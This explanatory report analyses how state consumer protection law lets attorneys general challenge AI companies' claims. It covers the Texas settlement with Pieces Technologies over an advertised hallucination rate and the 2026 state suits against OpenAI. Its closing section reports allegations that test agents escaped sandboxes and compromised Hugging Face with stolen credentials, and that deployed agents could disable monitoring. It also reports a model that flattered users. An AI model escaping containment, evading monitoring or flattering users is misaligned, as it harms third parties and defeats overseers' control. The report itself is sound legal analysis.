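# State attorneys general and consumer protection law as a check on what AI companies claim

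## State consumer protection law and the Massachusetts advisory on AI

Every US state has a law against unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade, known as a UDAP statute. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can enforce it in court. Most of these statutes date from the 1960s and 1970s, and attorneys general could apply them to artificial intelligence without any amendment. In 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over the error rate that the company claimed for its medical AI. Between June and November 2026 eleven states sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in disputes that are partly about how safe the company had said its products were. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so for now these older statutes are one of the main ways a government can hold an AI company to its claims.

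A UDAP statute can cover AI without mentioning it because it governs how a business treats the people it deals with, whatever it sells. A court has to decide whether the seller misled or unfairly harmed them, and the same test applies to a used car and a chatbot. The wording is modeled on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces nationwide, but it varies by state. The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) forbids "false, misleading, or deceptive" acts and gives a long list of examples, while California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

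### Deception, unfairness and puffery

Deception has three elements under federal law, and most states use a similar test. *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the federal test as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way.

A deception claim requires a statement or an omission. A company might write on its website that its tax chatbot checks every answer against the current tax code when it doesn't. Or it might know from its own tests that the chatbot gives wrong answers to self-employed people, and sell to them without disclosing this.

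The statement or omission must also be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Judges look at the overall impression, so a company that promises up-to-date answers on its homepage is probably still misleading consumers even if it admits deep in its terms of service that answers may be out of date. No one has to prove that the claim actually fooled someone, a point the advocacy group Free Press (2026) made about FTC cases in comments to the commission.

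The claim also has to be material, meaning that it would matter to someone's decision to buy or use the product. A claim that a chatbot's answers reflect this year's tax code is clearly material, but a false claim about which city its engineers work in probably isn't.

A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. Under the federal definition, it must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Suppose the tax chatbot files each return without letting users review it first, and they end up paying fines for its mistakes. That could be unfair even if everything the company told them was true. State definitions are often looser. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2025) treats a use of AI as potentially unfair if its negative impacts outweigh its utility, or if it offends public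 policy or is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous".

Deception law does not cover puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A company can call its software "the smartest way to do your taxes," but "makes fewer mistakes than an accountant" is a factual claim because someone could test it. Context can also turn puffery into a factual claim. In a 2000 case between two pizza chains, a federal appeals court treated the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." as puffery on its own, but as a factual claim once the advertiser ran it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. The rival chain still lost because it had not proved that the claim was material. The distinction is important for AI companies because their public statements about safety range from "we take safety seriously" to specific promises about what they will test before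 a release.

### What an attorney general can do, and has to prove

An attorney general's mildest tool is a warning, either a letter to one company or an advisory to a whole industry. A stronger tool is the power to investigate, which lets an attorney general use a subpoena or a civil investigative demand to compel a company to hand over documents or answer questions under oath before anyone has filed a lawsuit. This power is probably more useful than usual for AI claims, because the internal test results that could show a claim to be false are often not public.

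Many investigations end in an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written agreement by the company to follow set terms, usually without admitting a violation. If the company won't agree, the attorney general can sue, and will normally seek an injunction, a court order to stop or change the practice. A judge can grant a temporary injunction while the case goes on.

Most statutes also allow a civil penalty for each violation. Massachusetts allows up to $5,000 if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law, and California allows up to $2,500. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counts one for each of 100,000 subscribers who saw a false claim, the maximum in Massachusetts would be $500 million. Judges have wide discretion over the actual amount.

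Private plaintiffs can also sue under most UDAP statutes, but they have to prove more than an attorney general does. Under California's UCL they must have lost money or property, and those who allege fraud must have relied on the false statement. The Texas DTPA requires a consumer who sues over a false claim to show reliance and damage. In Massachusetts a consumer has to show an injury that the practice caused. An attorney general who seeks an injunction or penalties generally doesn't have to prove any of this. Few people could truthfully say that they subscribed to a chatbot because of a particular safety document, and even fewer could put a figure on their loss, so many claims about AI safety are much easier for a state to challenge than for a user.

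### The Massachusetts advisory of April 2024

On 16 April 2024 Andrea Joy Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts, issued an advisory, the mildest of these tools, to the whole AI industry. The four-page *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* covers developers, suppliers and users of AI. It relies mainly on Chapter 93A, the state's UDAP statute, and the regulations that attorneys general have issued under it. Those regulations define a "product" to include intangible goods and services, so they cover software. Campbell also quotes the state's highest court, which in 1983 described Chapter 93A as flexible and meant "to grow and change with the times".

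The attorney general argues for acting because developers promise that their AI systems are accurate, fair and effective, yet keep selling them while describing them as a "black box" whose workings they do not fully know. She also argues that most consumers lack the skill to test an AI system and often can't avoid one, because businesses use AI out of their sight.

Two of the practices on Campbell's list concern what companies claim. One is falsely advertising an AI system's quality, value or usability, for example by claiming a function it doesn't have. The other is misrepresenting its "reliability, manner of performance, safety, or condition". A company might call a system fully automated when people do part of the work. Or it might make "untested and unverified claims" that the system is as accurate as a human, more capable than a human at some task, better than non-AI products, free from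 bias, not open to malicious use, or compliant with the law. Campbell's use of "untested" seems to mean that a company can break the law by making such a claim without evidence, and that the state would not first have to prove the claim false.

Campbell also lists supplying a system that is defective or impractical for its advertised purpose, or one that is unfit for ordinary use, such as a system not robust enough to work outside a testing environment. She cites a 1999 decision in which the state's highest court upheld the attorney general's power to make handgun safety rules under Chapter 93A. The court considered poor performance especially unfair or deceptive when the average user cannot detect a product's hidden dangers or when warnings cannot prevent them, reasoning that also fits chatbots fairly well.

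The rest of the list covers deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots used to commit fraud, and breaches of other laws. Under the regulations, breaking federal consumer law or a state law that protects public health, safety or welfare can count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and so violate Chapter 93A.

Campbell writes that Chapter 93H, the state's Data Security Law, requires anyone who develops, supplies or uses AI to safeguard the personal information in it and give notice of breaches. Chapter 151B, the Anti-Discrimination Law, bars them from deploying systems that discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic, including systems that look neutral but in effect disadvantage a protected group. Violations of either law can lead to action under Chapter 93A. She adds that federal credit law still requires lenders who use AI to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

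The advisory creates no new duty. Campbell presents it as a clarification that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other product. The regulations behind most of the entries have legal force, but the AI examples are her office's interpretation of them, and a judge could disagree. At least one entry is broader than the case law. In 2013 the state's highest court held that breaking a public safety rule violates Chapter 93A only if the conduct is itself unfair or deceptive and takes place in trade. The advisory may still have a practical effect because it puts companies on notice, and penalties in Massachusetts depend on what a company knew or should have known.

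California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a similar document in January 2025. His list of false claims largely matches Campbell's, though he writes that such practices "may be unlawful" and she writes that they are. Bonta also warns that a supplier may be liable if it knew, or should have known, that others would use its AI to break the law.

### The federal overlap and the fight over preemption

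The FTC polices much of the same conduct under Section 5, and the Massachusetts legislature has directed the state's courts to be guided by federal interpretations of that section when they interpret Chapter 93A. The current dispute is over preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which calls for a single national standard in place of 50 state ones. In it he ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge "State AI laws" and the Commerce Department to deny certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. He also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. His main example was a Colorado law against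 algorithmic discrimination. The order does not mention general state consumer protection law.

The FTC responded on 1 July 2026, almost four months past the deadline. The FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to ask for public comment on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which covers deception but not unfairness. In the draft, the FTC argues that AI companies have led users to expect output that serves the users' own aims as accurately as possible, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other aim deceives them, even if it does so to comply with state law. It concludes that a state law "that requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" conflicts with Section 5 and has to give way (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*).

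The last step looks weakest. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them, prominently and persistently, what its model is designed to do. If that is right, a company can usually obey both the state law and Section 5. Arnold & Porter similarly says that state rules on transparency, risk management and discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. The firm also sets out a better argument for the FTC. Federal law can preempt a state law that does not strictly contradict it but stands as an obstacle to its purpose, and pressure on developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose might be such an obstacle.

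Campbell and 20 other attorneys general replied on 31 July 2026 in comments urging the FTC to abandon the statement (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). They argue that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted, and they cite the FTC's concession that its statute "does not expressly preempt state law". They also reject the idea that state law distorts an otherwise neutral output, because developers shape outputs at every stage, from choosing training data to later fine-tuning, and deliberately block some, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

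The two sides agree that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models, and the attorneys general add that companies may be legally accountable for those statements. In footnotes, the attorneys general cite published safety statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but state that they take no position on whether the statements are accurate.

No court has yet ruled on the FTC's theory. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before a judge could decide the suits challenging it. At the end of November, the FTC's statement was still a proposal and Congress had not passed a preemption statute, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an article from the trade news site Broadband Breakfast.

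Even a final statement would not affect most uses of a UDAP statute, because the theory applies to state laws that force a company to mislead its customers, and a general ban on deception prohibits misleading them. It might affect cases in which a state uses its UDAP statute to change what a model produces. In July 2025, for instance, Massachusetts settled under Chapter 93A with a student loan company that, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General, had screened applicants with discriminatory AI. An order to alter outputs in such a case is closer to what the FTC objects to.

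The draft could also influence state cases without preempting state law. In it, the FTC says that hallucinations, the false outputs that arise from a model's technical limits, do not in themselves raise a Section 5 issue. A court in a state that looks to the FTC for guidance might then be less willing to find wrong answers alone deceptive. The attorneys general object that hallucinations may come to reflect developers' design choices as the technology improves. The FTC would still treat false claims about how often a model hallucinates as a possible violation, so the draft offers little help to a company that advertises an error rate it can't support.

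The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar distinction. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is roughly what SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, covers. It would preserve generally applicable law, which on its face includes UDAP statutes. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November that state laws more protective than the bill should also remain in force, and Democrats will control the House from January.

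## The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies over a claimed error rate

In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas healthcare AI company that had advertised an error rate of this kind. Its software reads a hospital patient's electronic record and drafts summaries of the patient's condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024) that does not name them. In its November 2023 announcement, *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023), Pieces Technologies listed Houston Methodist, Children's Health, Texas Health Resources and Parkland among the health systems it worked with. These may be the same four hospitals.

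### The advertised rate

A hallucination in a clinical summary might be a diagnosis the patient never had or a drug no one prescribed. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) reported that Pieces claimed on its website that its product had a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, but a hospital that saw both could easily have taken them for separate test results.

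The figure had also fallen a hundredfold in three months. In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%" over its first million summaries, and wrote the same rate as "<.001" at the top of the release. By November it was advertising less than 0.001%. The product may have improved that much, or the company may have changed what it counted. Someone may also have added a percent sign to ".001", which would turn one in a thousand into one in 100,000, but the only evidence for this is the matching digits.

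Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated and concluded that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate". His office alleged that they "may have violated" the DTPA, which allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). But the office published neither its evidence nor its own estimate of the error rate, so the public record doesn't show whether the true rate was 2 or 200 in 100,000. Pieces may even have advertised an accurate rate without having the data to prove it.

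### What Pieces agreed to

The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, which needs a district court's approval under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) quotes and summarizes its main terms.

Under the first term, if Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly and conspicuously disclose what the metric means and how the company calculates it. For the disputed rate, Pieces would have to tell hospitals what counts as "severe" and what the 100,000 refers to. Alternatively, Pieces can have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. Neither option requires Pieces to publish a corrected rate, and it could presumably keep advertising the old one if it had the evidence.

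Pieces also may not make false or unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy, its testing and monitoring, its metrics or its training data. The word "unsubstantiated", like "untested" in the Massachusetts advisory, lets the state object to a number without first working out the right one. The company must not mislead customers about a product's function or purpose, and it must disclose any financial arrangement with endorsers. Such arrangements are a realistic concern in this market. Eight days before the settlement, Pieces Technologies (2024) announced a $25 million funding round that included Children's Health and quoted the health system's chief financial officer praising the company. The announcement disclosed the investment, as the assurance would require.

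Another set of terms concerns what customers receive with the product. Pieces has to give them documentation of:

- harmful or potentially harmful uses and misuses that it knows of or could reasonably know of, including misuses that make inaccurate outputs more likely
- the product's intended purpose, with any training that staff need to use it properly
- its known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks, such as physical or financial injury from an inaccurate output
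- whatever else a user reasonably needs to understand an output, watch for patterns of inaccuracy and avoid misuse.

These duties are broader than the original complaint, which was about an advertised error rate. They probably help patients more than the terms on metrics do, because a doctor who knows where the summaries tend to fail can check those places. Pieces had marketed the product as drafting notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", which could encourage staff to check less.

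The assurance contains no penalty, restitution or admission of wrongdoing. It lasts five years, though the attorney general can rescind it after one year if Pieces asks. There is no public sign that he has, so it should run until September 2029. Under Texas law, a breach would be prima facie evidence of a DTPA violation, which the company would have to rebut. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and used its technology in a new product, as described in Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. The assurance binds successors, so the sale did not end the obligations.

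### The company's objections

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also criticized Paxton's press release, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). The company said the assurance covered only how it reported hallucination rates, did not mention the safety of its products, and came with no evidence that the public interest had ever been at risk.

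Pieces has a point about the tone of the press release. Paxton's office wrote there that its investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", while the assurance uses only the weaker phrase "may have violated". The press release is also inconsistent, since a paragraph later the metrics only "may have deceived" hospitals. The company's complaint about safety is weaker. Texas did not establish that the product was unsafe, but Pieces agreed to warn customers about physical injury from inaccurate outputs, which is ordinarily a safety term.

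Pieces also argued that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in inpatient summaries, and that it had spent years developing its own. This seems to be true, and *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) still described structured methods for assessing the risks of AI clinical summaries as limited. But the argument also weakens the company's position, because if "severe" has no standard meaning, a hospital can't interpret the rate without the seller's definition.

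### How much evidence the claim needed

If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance that clinicians find none in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So by what statisticians call the rule of three, clinicians who find no severe errors in *n* summaries can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

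To support "below 1 in 100,000", Pieces would therefore have needed about 300,000 reviewed summaries without a single severe error. With one severe error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would have needed roughly 470,000. If a clinician took five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. That is possible for a company with several hospital clients, but it would be a very large study. In November 2023, Pieces said it had just passed two million summaries, so 300,000 would have been about 15% of all the summaries the product had generated.

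Pieces had a checking system, called SafeRead, which combined a second AI with oversight by board-certified clinicians. An automated check makes it feasible to screen hundreds of thousands of summaries, but the result is only as reliable as the check. If SafeRead missed half of all severe errors, Pieces would have to screen twice as many summaries and find no severe errors in order to support the same claim. Estimating how many errors SafeRead missed would require clinicians to read a large sample of the summaries it had passed.

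The calculation also depends on all the summaries coming from one unchanging product. But Pieces advertised that it would tailor its AI to individual hospital units and even individual physicians, and revise it quickly in response to feedback. A low error rate for last spring's version in a surgical ward would be weak evidence about this month's version in pediatrics.

In November 2023 the company described its figure as an "observed" severe hallucination rate. A claim about an observed rate could be literally accurate and still mislead a buyer. For example, a company that reviewed 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors would have an observed rate of zero, which is below 0.001%, but it could only rule out a true rate above 0.3%.

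It matters just as much whether the rate is per summary, per patient or per statement. By September 2024, Pieces reported more than 5.4 million summaries. At exactly 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain 54 severe errors. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries per patient, so a rate per patient would imply far fewer errors. If the rate were per statement, the total would be far higher. The table uses an illustrative assumption of 20 statements per summary.

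| "1 per 100,000" counts | Severe errors in 5.4 million summaries | Summaries to review, with no severe error found |
|---|---|---|
| patients | about 4 | about 4.2 million |
| summaries | 54 | about 300,000 |
| statements | about 1,080 | about 15,000 |

Pieces probably meant errors per summary, since its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, had predicted in August 2023 that the rate would fall below "1 error in 1 million summaries". But the advertised phrase, as Texas quoted it, gives no unit, and the expected number of errors differs by a factor of more than 250 between the top and bottom rows.

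The definition of "severe" can change the result even more. In a pilot at Stanford, 11 physicians received AI-drafted summaries of their patients' hospital stays and gave detailed feedback on 100 of them. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm, one summary as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Independent reviewers later decided that the one moderate case posed no risk. The same 100 summaries therefore have an error rate of 25%, 2% or zero, depending on whether one counts omissions, hallucinations or likely severe harm. By the rule of three, finding no severe cases in 100 summaries shows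 only that the severe rate was probably below 3%, a ceiling 3,000 times the rate that Pieces advertised.

A company could exclude omissions from its "hallucination rate" because the software made nothing up, yet a summary that leaves out a drug allergy could be as dangerous as one that invents a diagnosis. At Stanford, omissions were far more common than fabrications.

The rate of severe errors also depends on whether a seller counts them before or after doctors edit the draft. Abridge, another company that sells AI for clinical notes, classifies an unsupported claim as "major" if most clinicians would expect it to affect care badly, or see a real chance of substantial harm, when left uncorrected. A seller that counted only the errors that remained after doctors edited the draft would report a much lower rate for the same software. Both methods are defensible, but a hospital needs the rate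 before correction to decide how carefully its staff must read the drafts.

### Why the claim was easy to challenge

Pieces had advertised an error rate of 0.001%, a factual claim that let an investigator ask for the data behind it. Because the claim described the product's current performance, Texas could check whether the data supported it when the company advertised it. Amarasingham's remark that the company was "on track" for one error in a million was a forecast, and to challenge it Texas would probably have had to show that he had no reasonable basis for it when he made it. Materiality would have been fairly easy to argue, because Pieces used the 0.001% figure to sell to hospitals. Hospitals have an obvious reason to care how often software that writes in patients' records makes dangerous mistakes.

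Pieces' buyers were hospitals rather than patients, but this made less difference than one might expect because the DTPA bans deception in trade generally. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* presents the case as an application of consumer law to a company that sells to other businesses. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, write that the state goes further and claims authority over deceptive practices that don't involve consumers at all. They describe this as the attorney general's interpretation, and Pieces did not contest it in court.

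The buyers' identity does affect who else could have sued. The DTPA's definition of a consumer excludes business buyers with assets of $25 million or more, which probably bars most large private hospital systems from suing under it. They would have had to rely on their contracts, which Pieces said guaranteed a low rate of severe hallucinations, or on other law such as fraud. An error could injure patients, but they had bought nothing from Pieces, and most had presumably never seen its advertising. Under the DTPA, that left the attorney general as the most plausible plaintiff.

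Pieces could have argued that hospitals are expert buyers, with doctors and lawyers who can ask what "severe" means before they sign. Courts often judge an advertisement by its effect on the audience it targets, so a judge might have expected more skepticism from a hospital than from a patient. This argument is stronger for the definition of "severe" than for the claimed error rate. A hospital can ask for a definition by email, but checking the rate would require reviewing hundreds of thousands of summaries, and a single hospital might not produce that many in a year.

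No judge had to decide whether Pieces broke the law, because a court can approve an assurance without finding a violation. Pieces agreed to the terms, which may require more or less than the DTPA does. Singer and colleagues suggest that other AI companies treat the terms as a guide to what state enforcers expect, which seems sensible as a prediction of enforcement. But the settlement sets no precedent for the suit that Texas brought against OpenAI under the same statute in October 2026, which Smalley (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. No Texas court has yet decided whether an AI company violates the DTPA by advertising an error rate that the company cannot substantiate and the state cannot show to be false.

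## The 2026 state lawsuits over OpenAI's safety claims

Eleven states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, mostly over claims much vaguer than Pieces' error rate. Florida and the nine states that followed it in October object mainly to what OpenAI told users and parents about ChatGPT, such as that it helps keep teenagers safe. California, which sued last, objects to what the company told the public about how it tests experimental models. These complaints give only the states' account, but OpenAI has admitted some of the facts in them.

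### Florida

Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in a Highlands County court. According to News From The States, the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls policy that includes the words "Built with safety in mind", to which Uthmeier responds "Not so".

In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier argues that OpenAI misled Florida consumers, particularly parents. He challenges the claim, made in a LinkedIn post, that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". He also objects to claims about what OpenAI's models can do, such as Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". He alleges that OpenAI's advertisements, which showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, did not disclose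 that it makes mistakes.

"Core to our mission" is close to puffery, and so is the line about experts. The LinkedIn post is more specific, so it can be tested. An investigator can open an ordinary account, leave the settings alone and see what a 15-year-old gets. Uthmeier alleges that the free version doesn't check age, and that ChatGPT doesn't alert parents unless the family has chosen to link their accounts. If so, a parent who does nothing gets less protection than "by default" suggests. OpenAI can point out that the post promises only to help keep teens safe, and that its model has built-in protections for younger users.

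Uthmeier also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed that its safety testing was adequate. By his account, OpenAI cut the evaluation of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from months to one week to launch the model a day before a Google product, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o's responses at one point "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This admission supports the allegation that the model flattered users, but it doesn't show that OpenAI misdescribed its tests. Some of the research in the complaint is about AI chatbots or companions in general, so the state will need more evidence about ChatGPT itself.

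Four of the ten counts rely on Florida's UDAP statute. They cover deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices, and the collection of data from children under 13 in breach of COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The fraud count is probably harder to prove than the deception count, because it requires showing that consumers relied on what OpenAI told them.

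Florida is asking the court to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, failing to warn of them, or collecting young children's data without parental consent. It also seeks damages, including punitive damages, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

Uthmeier disclaims any federal claim, presumably to keep the case in a Florida court. A defendant can often move a case to federal court when the parties are citizens of different states, but a state doesn't count as a citizen for this purpose. OpenAI would probably have to argue that the suit raises a question of federal law, and the COPPA count best supports that argument. But Uthmeier says he cites COPPA only to show that the practice is unfair under Florida law.

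### The eight October suits

On 14 October Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the effort as coordinated and bipartisan. "Bipartisan" is a slight overstatement, since only Arizona of the eight has a Democratic attorney general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer.

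AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI told consumers ChatGPT was safe while designing it to be agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that people would trust it and use it longer. They claim the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans," said Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general.

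The allegation about design could succeed as an unfairness claim even if the advertising claims turn out to be puffery. Bird also alleges that ChatGPT poses as a "fake friend", and Florida lists the chatbot's first-person pronouns and emotive language among OpenAI's false representations. This theory is less certain because a reasonable adult knows that ChatGPT is software, whatever pronouns it uses. The argument is stronger for features aimed at teenagers.

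The suits also cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Fortune put this part of the dispute in its headline, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Vinyas (2026) compared the state complaints in *Vinyas's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Vinyas writes that most of the suits before California's treat incidents with rogue agents mainly as something OpenAI hid from ChatGPT's users, who might have wanted to know what the incidents implied about its models. Most also call unsafe testing itself unfair or unconscionable. Vinyas includes Florida among the states that invoke the incidents, but Florida's June complaint predates the main incident, so Vinyas must be referring to a later amendment or be mistaken.

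According to Vinyas, the orders the states want range from making OpenAI disclose incidents to stopping it from evaluating or developing new models until third parties have verified its guardrails. A judge who found only that OpenAI had advertised misleadingly would probably order it to correct the advertising. A state seeking to halt development would probably have to win on the claim that the testing itself is unfair.

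OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, but conceded that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls. A judge may decide that the new product makes a broad injunction unnecessary, but it wouldn't make an earlier false claim true. The states may struggle to use it as proof that the older version was inadequate, because rules of evidence usually restrict that kind of argument to avoid discouraging improvements.

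In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in similar litigation against Meta. Platformer estimates that the consumer protection approach has won $942 million from the company, while Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The two figures are too far apart to describe the same result. The first may be what states won in court, and the second what Meta agreed to pay. Either sum gives states a financial reason to try the same approach against OpenAI.

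### Texas

Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October under the DTPA, the statute it had used against Pieces, alleging that the company deceived consumers about safety. The maximum penalty is again $10,000 per violation. Texas could ask Pieces for the data behind a numerical claim, but "safe" has no agreed measure, so the state must first establish what consumers would have understood the word to mean.

Critics questioned Paxton's motive for suing. He was running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now competes with it, and he filed the suit 11 days before the election. The timing looks political, but Paxton had pursued Pieces before he entered the race, and the Democratic attorneys general of Arizona and California also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety. A political motive wouldn't make a misleading statement lawful, but it is a reason to give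 little weight to a press release and more to the evidence Texas produces in court.

### California and the attack on Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its testing. He says the company assured them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, secure environments that the models could not escape. He says it also promised that experimental sessions ran "under strict control and with constant oversight".

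Those are Bonta's words in the introduction to the complaint, and OpenAI's original wording could matter a great deal. If OpenAI said only that it tests models in sandboxes, that might be true even if one sandbox failed, but a claim that the sandboxes prevent escapes would be much harder to defend.

Bonta's main evidence is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In an August report, OpenAI acknowledged that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

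The complaint adds several allegations about what OpenAI knew and did:

- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources.
- It broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.
- It admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
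- It withheld detailed information about those incidents from investigators.

According to Bonta, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That is hard to reconcile with constant oversight and may be the best evidence in the case. The breach of internal policies is less direct evidence of deception, because breaking a rule the company never mentioned doesn't mislead anyone. Bonta therefore has to connect those policies to something OpenAI told the public.

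OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to the complaint. How much the gap between 27 and 80 matters depends on how OpenAI described the 27. Omitting more than 50 others could easily mislead people if OpenAI presented the list as complete. The gap would be weaker evidence that it misled people if OpenAI had explained that it published only incidents that affected outsiders. The larger total might also include minor cases, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it was supposed to be blocked from.

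Bonta writes that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He announced the investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. That is a short time for a large company to produce internal records, but long enough to list the known incidents. The suit gives Bonta another way to get the records, because each side must hand over relevant documents in discovery.

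Some of his other evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he cites the company's October disclosure that agents deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The drawback of using disclosures this way is that other developers might conclude it is safer to publish less. But if companies could avoid liability by confessing afterwards, they would have little reason to make accurate claims.

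### California's three theories

Bonta's first theory is that OpenAI engaged in fraudulent practices under the UCL. OpenAI can argue that its statements about testing were not material, because people choose a chatbot for its answers and don't care how the company isolates its experiments. It has also said that the July incident didn't affect customer data or the service. Bonta could respond that customers do care whether a company they trust with private information can control its own systems.

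Vinyas notes that Bonta also treats the agents' conduct as fraudulent, because they got into other companies' systems through impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials. This looks like a stretch for a consumer protection statute. The agents may have fooled a login system, but it is less clear that they deceived a member of the public or that their conduct counts as OpenAI's business practice.

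The second theory is that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk. Under this theory, the victims could be people who had never used ChatGPT. He objects that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while it trains and tests models. OpenAI can justify part of this, because testers have to turn off a model's refusals to find out how dangerous it would be without them. But turning them off makes reliable containment more important, and the Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI's containment failed.

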